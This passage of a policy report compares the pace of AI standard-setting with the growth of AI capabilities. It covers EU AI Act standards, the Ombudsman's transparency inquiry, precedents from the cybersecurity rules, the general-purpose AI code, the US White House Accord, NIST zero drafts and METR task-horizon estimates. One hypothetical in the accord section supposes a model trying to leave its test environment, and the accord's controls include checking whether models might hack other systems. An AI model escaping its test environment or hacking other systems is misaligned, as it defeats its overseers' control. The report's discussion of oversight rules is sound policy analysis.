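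The novelty of the subject probably explains more of the delay. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft. The European Commission says the main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and what each should cover. A committee normally settles a standard's scope near the start, but here it was still a problem two months before the drafts were due.

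The Commission's checklist is also hard to meet because it requires tests that other people can repeat and that show objectively whether a product complies with the law. Engineers have had a long time to develop such tests for lifts, but for many properties of AI systems the committee has to choose among methods that researchers still dispute. Quality management came first, which supports this explanation, since companies have used quality management standards for decades.

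Even there, the committee couldn't copy an existing text. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity, including harm to people's fundamental rights. A company could manage the risks to its own objectives very well while its software rejected applicants because of their ethnicity. The Commission cited this difference when it ruled out ISO/IEC 42001, so the link between the law's aims and the extra work is well documented for the committee's standard. The problem is likely to be worse for the standards on data and accuracy, where engineers may have to quantify how much unequal treatment is acceptable.

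The evidence about the committee's size is weaker. CEN and CENELEC say that JTC 21 has attracted the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation, and a larger group has more comments to settle. They evidently thought size was part of the problem, because in October 2025 they gave six of the most delayed drafts to a small group. A year later, EN 18286 was still the only published standard, and it had already been about to enter its enquiry when they created the group. This doesn't prove that small groups are no faster, because the six drafts started furthest behind and a finished draft still takes many months to publish.

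Volunteer labour is a plausible cause of the delay, but nobody has measured its effect on these standards. Huitema's study of the IETF found that busy authors caused several long delays there. Lack of money is a clearer problem for groups outside industry. The EU pays about €1.37 million a year to ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation. These sums cover all their standards work, of which AI is a small part. The Commission acknowledges that long projects are especially hard for such groups, because the cost of taking part rises with every extra year.

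The evidence suggests that the Commission asked for something new but set deadlines suited to a familiar subject. More staff or a smaller committee might have saved months, but probably not enough to meet the April 2025 deadline.

The 2026 regulation also adds to the committee's work by requiring the Commission to request further standards that would let a manufacturer meet the AI Act and the law covering its product together. These must build on AI standards that already have legal effect, so for most subjects the committee can't finish them until it has finished the current set.

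### Faster drafting and its price

CEN and CENELEC called the October 2025 measures exceptional and temporary. They changed the usual process in two places:

1. A small group of experts who were already active finishes each of the six delayed drafts. The working group, which would normally write the text, sees it for information and final comments.
2. The draft goes out for public enquiry as usual. If the result is positive, CEN and CENELEC can skip the formal vote and publish. They leave the comments from the enquiry for the next version, which the committee starts preparing straight after publication.

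There is a good case for this. National members and outside groups can still comment during the enquiry, and a clearly bad draft can still fail. Waiting for perfect consensus may also hurt some of the people consensus should protect, because small companies depend more on a standard than large ones, which can pay lawyers to work out what the Act requires. More time doesn't guarantee a better text either. In Huston's experience at the IETF, a draft still seemed to contain errors after 22 revisions.

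The second change is arguably more worrying for its effect on comments than for its effect on voting. Suppose a consumer group notices during the enquiry that a test for bias ignores disabled applicants. Under the normal process, the committee has to deal with the comment before the final vote. Under the accelerated one, it can publish the faulty test and fix it later. Once the standard has legal effect, authorities must presume that a system passing the test meets the requirement. The corrected version would need its own enquiry and its own reference in the Official Journal, steps that took EN 18286 nearly a year.

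The Commission provides some protection against this. It reviews each standard before giving it legal effect, and the Parliament or a member state can object afterwards. Its officials also attend the committee's meetings to catch problems early. The Commission says that past standards often failed its final review or needed more revision. It gave EN 18286 legal effect in only about three months, which suggests that early involvement helped. However, a standard on company procedures is easier to check than one full of technical tests.

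Skipping the formal vote may not save much time. EN 18286 took 32 weeks from the start of its enquiry to approval. Under the ISO/IEC rules, an enquiry ballot lasts 12 weeks and a final vote six. If European votes take about as long, most of the remaining time must go into something else, such as revising the text. Leaving comments unresolved saves much more time, but it also creates the risk.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

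Knowing who is in a drafting group matters more when the group is smaller. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. It argued that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting, and it wanted the Commission to disclose experts' employers, consultants' clients and meeting minutes.

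The legal argument rests on two judgments by the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to them. Corporate Europe Observatory reasoned that if a standard is part of the law, the public should be able to see who writes it.

The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal, so the judgments don't cover drafts or minutes. It added that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell standards. The European Ombudsman noted in May 2026 that the court had not decided whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission's argument is therefore reasonable but untested.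 If it is right, the public gains the right to see a standard only when it is too late to influence it.

Outsiders can't easily check whether industry dominates the committee. Its online platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them, and its code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation. The Commission holds no official statistics, but cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. However, an "independent" expert could be a consultant with clients in the industry, and the number of experts from each group doesn't show who writes the text.

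The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration by the Commission in a decision of 25 November 2026 (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). But two days later she announced that she had asked the Commission to secure more openness from the bodies that write the standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). An Ombudsman's requests aren't binding, so the change depends on the Commission and on those bodies, CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations.

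Standards bodies can be more open without taking longer. The IETF works in public, and its median document takes about as long as EN 18286 did. Publishing minutes might make some experts more guarded and companies less willing to compromise in public, but naming the members of a group that is writing six drafts would take only an afternoon.

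## What rule-makers have done when standards were late

The EU postponed its high-risk AI duties partly because the standards weren't ready. Instead of postponing, rule-makers can recognise the sound parts of an imperfect standard, keep the legal date even if the standards are late, or use a substitute. They can also set companies much shorter deadlines, or give a committee a draft to start from. These options differ in how soon companies have something to follow, how safely they can rely on it, who has a say in the text and how easy it is to change.

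### Postponing the cybersecurity rules for radio equipment

The Radio Equipment Directive is the EU's law on products that send or receive radio signals. In October 2021, the European Commission used it to set cybersecurity rules. Many connected devices, including phones, toys and baby monitors, would have to protect personal data and avoid harming networks. Devices that handle money would also have to guard against fraud.

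| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2021 | The Commission adopts the rules, to apply from 1 August 2024 |
| 5 August 2022 | It requests standards by 30 September 2023 |
| 20 July 2023 | It moves the start of the rules to 1 August 2025 |
| 30 January 2025 | The standards gain legal effect, with restrictions |
| 1 August 2025 | The rules begin to apply |
| 11 December 2027 | The rules end, and the Cyber Resilience Act replaces them |

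The European Commission adopted the rules 33 months before they were due to start, but let nine of those months pass before requesting standards. It then gave CEN and CENELEC less than 14 months to write them. The two organisations asked for at least nine more months, because the subject was complex and nobody had written harmonised standards on it before. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2444* (2023) postponed the start date by a year.

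Euralarm, a trade association for the security equipment industry, had asked for a delay of 12 to 18 months, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *Euralarm calls to postpone date for Radio Equipment Directive* (2023). The European Commission's (2023) public consultation received 45 responses, 36 from industry and two from consumer associations. Some respondents wanted a longer delay. Others argued that wireless devices were insecure and manufacturers needed to act urgently, and some laboratories were already prepared to test products. The Commission answered that manufacturers were free to comply early. This was true but not very persuasive, because a company that did so would have paid for security work its competitors could put off.

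The three standards, which share the number EN 18031, gained legal effect 16 months after their original deadline. The postponement gave companies six months to apply them before the rules took effect. Without it, the rules would have applied for six months before companies had a recognised standard. A week before the standards gained legal effect, LightingEurope (2025), which represents lighting manufacturers, pointed out that companies typically need at least a year and that test laboratories had limited capacity. The postponement therefore allowed enough time to complete the standards, but probably not enough for some companies to apply them.

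Nemko (2023), a testing company, wrote that the one-year delay was "not good news" for consumers, because they had no good way to tell whether a product was secure. Nemko sells security tests, so it had an interest in an early start, but its point is fair. The Product Compliance Institute (2025) reports that the Commission will repeal the rules in December 2027, so the delay means they will have applied for about 28 months instead of 40.

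### Recognising part of a standard

The European Commission found faults in the EN 18031 standards but did not send them back. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* gives them legal effect while withholding the presumption of conformity where officials considered the text inadequate.

| Fault in the standards | Products affected | How the manufacturer can comply |
|---|---|---|
| Users may go without a password | All products the standards cover | Require a password, or use an outside assessor |
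| Some methods of controlling access may leave parents without control | Toys and childcare equipment | Provide parental control, or use an outside assessor |
| None of the listed methods for secure updates is enough by itself to protect money | Equipment that handles money | Use an outside assessor |

The standards also contain sections of "rationale" and "guidance", which carry no presumption because they explain the requirements without adding any.

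A manufacturer can assess its own product only if it applies the standards and avoids the restricted options. The maker of a smart speaker can avoid those options by requiring the owner to set a password. But a company whose payment device falls under the clause on secure updates needs an outside assessor however well it designs the device, according to the European Commission's *Guidance on the application of the harmonised standards series EN 18031:2024*. When the Commission issued that guidance, 24 organisations had authority to carry out these assessments.

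Partial recognition was probably better than another round of drafting. EN 18286, the AI Act's first standard, took seven months from the start of its enquiry to approval, and the radio rules were due to start in six months. Partial recognition gave manufacturers of most devices a standard they could use, and the Commission didn't have to approve a test it considered unsafe.

The same approach could help with the AI Act's standards. If a standard on bias contained one poor test, the Commission could withhold the presumption of conformity from that test and recognise the rest. Companies would still need another way to meet the requirement, and an outside assessor might struggle to provide one if researchers disagreed about how to measure bias.

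### Keeping the date: the Cyber Resilience Act

In October 2024, the EU adopted the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for most hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network. Its provisions start to apply on three main dates.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules on the organisations that assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers' duty to report severe incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting |
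| 11 December 2027 | The remaining requirements, including secure design |

Staggering the dates when duties take effect lets some of them start before standards are ready. For example, a company can report that attackers are exploiting its product even if there is no agreed way to test whether the design was secure.

The European Commission requested standards for the Cyber Resilience Act in February 2025. The first was published 21 months later, on 18 November 2026, with more than 30 others still in preparation, according to the Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. It covers general principles for managing security throughout a product's life. Standards for particular products are due to build on it and will contain the detailed requirements. As with the AI Act, the general procedures came before the detailed tests.

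DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, objected to this order in its *Recommendations on updated draft CRA standardisation request* (2024). It warned that the draft request made committees finish the general standards before the product-specific ones, which could leave manufacturers too little time to adopt them. The plan was still changing in July 2026, when the European Commission gave notice of an amendment in its *Draft standardisation request* (2026).

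The Commission's request for standards left 34 months before the main requirements apply. The radio equipment standards took 30 months from request to legal effect, a pace that would meet the deadline. EN 18286 took 41 months, which would miss it by seven. With more than 30 standards in preparation, probably only some will be ready in time.

Even timely standards will leave companies little time to prepare. The first standard came out nearly 13 months before the main requirements apply. Any standard that comes out after 11 December 2026 will leave less than a year, which LightingEurope considers the minimum. If the Commission takes three months to recognise a standard, as it did with EN 18286, companies that wait for legal certainty will have even less time.

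A missing standard is most expensive for companies whose products the Act classes as "important", which need stricter checks. The lower class of important products includes password managers and routers. According to a European Commission notice to the World Trade Organization, their manufacturers must either follow harmonised standards, common specifications or a European certification scheme, or use an outside assessor. The maker of an ordinary connected lamp can assess its own product with or without a standard.

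Keeping the date therefore protects buyers sooner and gives companies less reason to stall the committee, but it passes much of the cost of a late standard to manufacturers. Small companies may find this hardest, because an outside assessment costs them more relative to their sales. Assessments could also cost more near the deadline if many companies need the same assessors at once.

### A code of practice for general-purpose AI

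An *interim instrument* is used in place of a standard until the standard exists. The Wi-Fi Alliance's tests against a draft of 802.11n served a similar purpose. For general-purpose AI models, the EU used a code of practice that independent experts drafted with help from companies, researchers and campaign groups.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | Nearly 1,000 participants begin work |
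| 14 November 2024 | The experts publish a first draft |
| December 2024 and March 2025 | They publish two more drafts |
| 2 May 2025 | The legal deadline for the code passes |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the final code |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties for general-purpose models begin |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce them begins |

The code took just over nine months from the first meeting to publication, compared with 38 months from request to publication for EN 18286. It was still ten weeks late, and companies had only 23 days to read the final version before their duties began. The extra year before enforcement made the short notice less of a problem.

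The code was written quickly partly because the experts could read participants' comments and then settle the text without a vote, while a standards committee has to find consensus and then win the support of national bodies. The AI Act also reduced the benefit of stalling, because the Commission could have written common rules itself if the code had not been ready by August 2025. In Farrell and Simcoe's model, a neutral party that will eventually break a deadlock has a similar effect.

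Most leading developers signed the code in the summer of 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, leaving out those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. Meta still had to obey the Act and find its own way to show that it did.

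Signing the code doesn't give a company a presumption of conformity. The European Commission describes codes and standards as similar practical tools, but says the presumption is "unique to harmonised standards". This difference is justified because the code didn't go through the legal checks that a harmonised standard has to pass.

In practice, signatories may have more protection than this suggests. The Commission enforces the duties for general-purpose models and has endorsed the code, so punishing a company for following it would be awkward. But this protection depends on the Commission's likely behaviour, and a court could still disagree with the Commission's reading of the Act.

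The code also left some questions open. One of its commitments requires developers to assign responsibility for managing the most serious risks across four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. More than 15 months after the code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) found that this commitment particularly needed clarification and provided a detailed checklist. Until then, companies that signed in 2025 had to work out for themselves what the commitment meant.

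A code should be easier to revise than a harmonised standard, since a new version needs no national ballots or reference in the Official Journal. But companies can decline to sign a code, and if the experts made it much stricter after a new generation of models, some current signatories might join Meta in declining.

According to the European Parliament, the Commission had still not requested the standard that would follow the code by October 2026. Developers therefore have no date by which they can expect the stronger legal protection it would bring.

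### Specifications written by the Commission

The Commission can sometimes write the technical rules itself. Under Article 41 of the AI Act, it may adopt *common specifications* if two conditions are met:

1. It has asked for a harmonised standard, but no standards body accepted the request, the standard is late, or the result doesn't follow the request or protect fundamental rights well enough.
2. No suitable standard has legal effect, and the Commission doesn't expect one within a reasonable time.

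A system that follows common specifications is presumed to conform, as it would be if it followed a harmonised standard. A provider that does not follow them must show that its own solution is at least as good. When a harmonised standard on the same subject gains legal effect, the Commission must repeal the matching part of its specifications.

The high-risk standards clearly met the first condition when CEN and CENELEC missed their August 2025 deadline. Whether they met the second is harder to judge, because committees were still working and the Commission could reasonably expect results. The Commission can't use this power for general-purpose models without first requesting a standard. It has instead proposed a postponement for high-risk systems and relied on the code for general-purpose models.

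Writing specifications in-house can also take years. The EU's 2017 law on medical devices also covers some products with no medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses and fillers for smoothing wrinkles, but only once the Commission has written common specifications for them. The law set a deadline of May 2020, which lawmakers later extended by a year. The Commission adopted the specifications in December 2022, more than five and a half years after the law. Officials need technical knowledge, advice from outside experts and the agreement of member states, even though they don't have to find consensus among companies.

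This option offers more legal certainty than any other substitute for a standard. It could be especially useful where companies gain from delay, because a credible threat that the Commission will write the rules would give them a reason to finish their own. The main drawback is that fewer people who build the products help to write the text. In a well-understood field, the Commission could make up for this by consulting experts. But on a disputed question, such as how to test whether human oversight of an AI system works, its officials would face much the same difficulty as the committee.

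### The White House Accord

In the United States, six AI companies promised to write standards for themselves. President Trump and their executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI, on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

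1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, or might hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

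The two-page accord set no deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
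| End of 2026 | Publish a timetable for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The companies therefore have about four months from signing the accord to put their minimum standards in place, and less than two from when the deadline was set. EN 18286 took nearly ten times as long to reach publication. But the White House describes the companies' standards as "minimum internal standards for internal controls", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. An internal standard needs only the company's own approval, and its results don't have to be comparable with another company's. The need for comparable results is much of the reason technical standards are slow to write.

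Suppose one company's standard requires it to stop testing a model after the model tries once to leave its test environment, while another's allows three attempts if staff review each one. Both companies could meet the January deadline. An auditor could check whether each followed its own rule, but would need an outside benchmark to decide whether either rule was strict enough. The companies also have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

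Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was more positive. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that he pointed to the several layers of auditing and stressed that the public needs confidence that the technology works as intended.

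An internal team and an outside auditor could catch problems that a company would otherwise miss, and the public doesn't have to wait years for these checks. A company can also update its own standard as soon as a new model makes it outdated, but it can weaken the standard just as quickly. Trump called the accord morally binding, but a court can't enforce a moral obligation. Only the companies and the administration were directly involved in setting the deadlines.

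The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and they accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. If they settled on common tests, a law could refer to them, as California's AI law refers to widely adopted specifications for recording where media came from. Until then, the January deadline will test how quickly companies can write rules for themselves, which is much easier than agreeing on shared rules.

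### NIST's drafts for standards committees

The US standards institute NIST is trying to speed up committees by doing some of their work in advance. In March 2025, it announced a pilot project to write *zero drafts*, detailed texts that a standards body can start from when it begins a new project. NIST asks outsiders which subjects matter most. It then publishes an outline, uses the responses to write a draft and revises that after further comments. Finally, it submits the text to a standards body, whose members can change it.

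The pilot covers two subjects:

- The first draft gives guidance on the information that developers should publish about AI models and datasets. NIST released it in July 2026 and accepted comments until 16 September. It expects to revise the draft at least once more before submitting it.
- The second draft will offer a general framework for testing and evaluating AI systems. NIST has published a detailed outline of it.

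ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) says the zero draft is meant to speed up drafting and broaden participation. These aims can conflict, because more participants usually mean more comments to settle. NIST tries to avoid the conflict by collecting views before the formal process begins. People can send an email or speak at a listening session without spending several years on a committee, which should help small companies and campaign groups in particular. These groups may still lose influence later, when the committee's regular members revise the text.

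A neutral first draft could also reduce the disputes described in the economic models, because companies that start from NIST's text don't have to accept a rival's design. This would help most where companies disagree for commercial reasons, and less where nobody yet knows how to run a good test.

NIST has chosen its subjects cautiously, looking for topics that have a solid body of research and are mature enough to standardise. Its testing draft will avoid specific methods, which should make it last longer, since a framework for planning tests doesn't become outdated whenever a new model appears. But it also won't specify which test a company should run or what score is good enough, the details that the AI Act's committee has found hardest to supply.

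The time saved is still unknown. NIST took about 16 months to go from announcing the project to publishing its first full draft. If it submits the final version in January 2027, it will have spent 22 months on the project. The draft will then save time only if it shortens the committee's work by more than 22 months, or if the committee would have spent some of those months preparing anyway. A committee that needed three years would publish the standard in January 2030, and one that needed 18 months would publish it in July 2028.

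The documents also have no legal effect of their own, and a standards body could reject or heavily change them. Dunietz, in *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, describes the project as a pilot whose effect on speed and participation NIST has yet to determine. Companies can already follow the published draft's advice on documentation, though, so the project's usefulness doesn't depend entirely on the committee.

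## Comparing the two speeds: estimates and implications

A zero draft might save a committee some months, but standards lag AI capabilities by years. The length of the lag depends on the kind of standard and on when it is considered mature.

### The latencies side by side

Each row below begins at the project's formal start or, for IETF documents, at the first draft. The further wait ends when half the market uses the standard or, for standards that support a law, when the standard gains legal effect. Cells are blank where there is no reliable figure.

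| Standard | Start | Months to publication | Further months to half the market or legal effect | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-quantum key exchange in TLS | March 2025 | 17 | Minus 9 to 10 | About 7 |
| C2PA 1.0 | February 2021 | 10 | | At least 10 |
| First Cyber Resilience Act standard | February 2025 | 21 | | At least 21 |
| EN 18031 (radio equipment) | August 2022 | | | 30 |
| Median IETF document of 2020 | First draft | 38 | | At least 38 |
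| EN 18286 (AI quality management) | May 2023 | 38 | 3 | 41 |
| Most other AI Act standards | May 2023 | Over 43, unfinished | | Over 43 |
| JPEG | November 1986 | 70 | | At least 70 |
| Wi-Fi 7 | March 2019 | 76 | | At least 76 |
| TLS 1.2 | 2006 | About 24 | At least 60 | At least 84 |
| TLS 1.3 | April 2014 | 52 | 36 or less | 88 or less |
| First Wi-Fi standard | 1990 | About 84 | About 156 | About 240 |
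| EMV worldwide | 1990s | | About 240 | Over 240 |

The totals run from about seven months to more than 20 years, so ranges for particular purposes are more useful than an overall average. Writing a standard usually takes about 1.5 to 6.5 years. The standards for EU law that have gained legal effect took 30 to 41 months, but most of those for the AI Act have already taken more than 43 months. Once written, a standard that needs new equipment can take more than a decade to spread.

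TLS, Wi-Fi, JPEG, EMV and C2PA are also a biased sample because they are well known. Standards that nobody adopted rarely get a case history, so the adoption times above are underestimates. The bias in drafting times could go either way. Important standards attract more arguments and checking, which slows drafting, but companies are also more willing to pay engineers to finish them.

Committee records correct for much of this bias because they include obscure documents as well as famous ones. TLS 1.3 took 52 months, compared with the IETF's median of 38. The records also include failed projects, which made up about three-quarters of those Ganglmair and colleagues followed. But the records end at publication, so they do much less to correct estimates of adoption time.

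McQuistin and colleagues studied what successful RFCs had in common. They used data from another research team, which had labelled 251 RFCs by whether they succeeded; 155 of those RFCs had full records in the IETF's database. The successful ones tended to build on existing work and have well-defined requirements. This isn't encouraging for AI standards, where the committee often has little to build on, although internet protocols may be a poor guide to rules for AI.

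### How far AI moves during the wait

If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every *D* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*) over a latency of *L* months. With METR's original doubling time of seven months, the IETF's latency of 38 months is 5.4 doublings, or 43-fold growth. With a doubling time of four months, it is 9.5 doublings, or about 720-fold growth.

The table repeats the calculation in days, using more recent estimates. The 196.5-day figure, for the whole period since 2019, comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

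| Wait | 196.5 days per doubling (since 2019) | 129 days (since 2023) | 110 days (November 2026 update) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, enquiry to legal effect (349 days) | 3.4 | 6.5 | 9 |
| Median IETF document (1,170 days) | 62 | 540 | 1,600 |
| EN 18286, request to legal effect (41 months) | 82 | 820 | 2,600 |
| The Commission's six-year average | 2,300 | 130,000 | 1,000,000 |

For a typical standard, the best current estimate is growth of several hundredfold. The central figure is 540-fold, but the 95% confidence interval around the 129-day doubling time gives a range from about 170-fold to 2,400-fold. The estimate also depends heavily on METR's choice of tasks. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the growth over 1,170 days from about 135-fold to about 490-fold.

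The formula also holds only if the doubling continues at the same pace. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) uses a sizeable share of the computing budget. Tenfold growth a year means a doubling about every 110 days, the same as METR's November figure, so growth hadn't slowed by then. If the doubling time went back to seven months halfway through a 1,170-day project, total growth would be about 270-fold instead of 1,600-fold.

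The bottom row is an extrapolation too large to test. After millionfold growth, a model that can do a 40-hour task today would do tasks that take one person 20,000 working years. Nobody could set such a task or time a human doing it. METR already warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then.

### What the growth figure doesn't mean

The 540-fold growth is in the length of software task that a model has an even chance of completing. It doesn't mean AI becomes 540 times as intelligent, useful or dangerous. The length is also an average over very different tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also expects horizons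 across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of task.

The 540-fold figure is useful only for giving a committee some idea of how different the systems on sale at publication could be from today's, if the standard depends on how much a system can do unaided. It doesn't mean that a standard is 540 times out of date. For example, a program that ranks job applicants doesn't work on a task for hours, so the trend has no direct bearing on how to measure its bias.

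People who follow the field closely have also found this kind of growth hard to predict, and a standards committee of part-time volunteers is unlikely to do better. In January 2026, Cotra gave only a one-in-five chance that the longest horizon would exceed about 40 hours by the end of the year. By November, METR's newest results were at about a work week.

### Which drafts can meet the December 2027 date

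EN 18286 gained legal effect 349 days after its enquiry opened. Adding 349 days to the enquiry dates of the other AI Act drafts gives a rough forecast of when they might do the same.

CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), on cybersecurity, entered its enquiry on 7 May 2026. CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), on logging, followed on 28 May, and CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) entered its enquiry in the same month. For human oversight, the date is when the enquiry started in Germany, as given in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German national standards body.

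| Draft | Enquiry opened | Legal effect at the pace of EN 18286 | Days to spare before 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 7 May 2026 | 21 April 2027 | 225 |
| Risk management | May 2026 | 15 April to 15 May 2027 | 201 to 231 |
| Logging | 28 May 2026 | 12 May 2027 | 204 |
| Human oversight | 7 August 2026 (Germany) | 22 July 2027 | 133 |
| Any draft that enters enquiry after 18 December 2026 | | After 2 December 2027 | None |

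All four named drafts would arrive before the duties for Annex III systems begin, but none would leave the 12 months that Kilian and his co-authors think companies need. The cybersecurity draft could take 64% longer than EN 18286 and still be ready by the time the duties begin, and the human oversight draft could take 38% longer.

The standards on data and accuracy are more worrying. According to DIN, work on the dataset standard began in September 2024, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* dates the start of the accuracy and robustness project to May 2025. If a draft on either subject enters its enquiry after mid-December, it will have to move faster than EN 18286 did, even though these are among the hardest subjects in the set.

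A forecast from one finished standard is weak, and several things could make it too optimistic:

- EN 18286 was probably the easiest of the set. It entered its enquiry 50 days after the due date in CEN's *prEN 18286* (2026). The cybersecurity draft was 253 days late by the same measure, and the logging draft 470.
- Plans have already slipped. While the EN 18286 enquiry was still open, CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* expected risk management to follow "soon". It followed at least three months after that enquiry closed.
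- National enquiries don't all run at the same time. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives 11 September to 11 November for the version with a German text. Counting 349 days from that September date gives 26 August 2027.
- The drafts depend on each other. Some requirements in the logging draft refer to the risk management standard and to an international standard on logging, neither of which was finished when the logging draft went out.

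Other factors could make the estimate too pessimistic. CEN and CENELEC can skip the final vote on the delayed drafts. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) also reports that a new calendar sets strict time limits for settling comments, though the committee updates the dates regularly. Enquiries may also be shorter than the 12 weeks that Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* gives for EN 18286. CEN ran the cybersecurity enquiry from 7 May to 6 July, a little under nine weeks.

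CEN's catalogue lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date for the logging standard. If the Commission then took three months to recognise it, as it did with EN 18286, the standard would gain legal effect around the end of August. That is more than three months later than the forecast, but still in time.

The four drafts therefore have a reasonable chance of meeting the date, but any draft that enters enquiry in 2027 will probably miss it. EN 18286 received approval 224 days after its enquiry opened. The cybersecurity draft will reach the same point on 17 December 2026, which will provide an early check on this estimate.

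### The argument that the rules are empty or outdated

Critics of relying on standards for AI rules often make a version of this argument:

1. Standards take years.
2. AI changes within months.
3. What a standard requires depends on the features of AI that change.
4. Nothing else does the standard's job in the meantime.
5. So rules that rely on standards are empty until the standards arrive, and outdated afterwards.

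The complaint that a rule is empty is separate from the complaint that it is outdated. A rule can be empty even if AI doesn't change, as long as its standard is late and nothing replaces it. It becomes outdated only if AI changes quickly and the content depends on what changes, and a good substitute during the wait doesn't fix that.

Standards clearly take years to develop, but the European AI committee has been active. By July 2026, it had published 18 documents and was working on 35 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. One of the 18 sets out the skills a professional AI ethicist should have. Only EN 18286 has legal effect under the AI Act, so the committee's total output is weak evidence of how soon companies will get the standards they are waiting for.

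AI changes within months for the companies that build the leading models, but the high-risk rules mostly cover products such as screening programs, which customers adopt more slowly. The share of EU companies using any AI has doubled about every 18 months. At that rate, it would grow a little over fourfold during a median IETF project, compared with 540-fold for task length. The adoption figure is also the better guide to how many people a missing rule affects.

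Companies have alternatives while standards are missing, so the premise that nothing fills the gap is the weakest. General-purpose models have a code of practice, and a provider of a high-risk system can usually justify its own methods, which it can base on existing international standards. Portail Qualité counts 44 published standards from the international AI committee of ISO and IEC, including ones on data quality, unwanted bias and the robustness of neural networks. Following them gives a company no presumption of conformity, but it would be easier to defend than a method the company made up. The premise holds best for biometric systems and certain products, whose makers need an outside assessor if the standards are missing.

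Lawmakers postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties so that they wouldn't take effect while still vague. The delay doesn't help applicants whom a faulty screening program rejects in 2026, because a duty that hasn't started protects them no more than a vague one would, and probably less.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks Brussels merely bought itself time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a finished standard wouldn't fix. But the extra time still has some value. Companies would have had no standard with legal effect on the original date, 2 August 2026, but they will have five on the new date if the forecast is right.

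Others focus more on what the standards will do once they exist. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes them as translating legal requirements into technical specifications that help providers show compliance. Smith expects EN 18286 to reduce legal uncertainty significantly and make it easier to sell AI systems in the EU. Both can be right without answering Raposo, because a company can know what a rule requires and still find it excessive.

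That leaves the premise about content, which decides whether a late standard is also an outdated one.

### Which requirements age fastest

The AI Act's standards contain several kinds of requirement, which the table ranks by how quickly they are likely to become outdated, slowest first. The ranking is a judgement based on what the requirements depend on, since most of the standards are too new for anyone to have observed this directly.

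| Kind of requirement | Example | What would make it outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Company procedure | Report serious incidents to the authorities | A change in the law |
| Duty to set criteria | Decide in advance which risks are acceptable | Very little |
| Record-keeping | Log events that could reveal a danger | A new kind of event |
| Measurement method | Check how representative a dataset is | A new way of building or training systems |
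| Security test | Try inputs designed to cause mistakes | A new attack |
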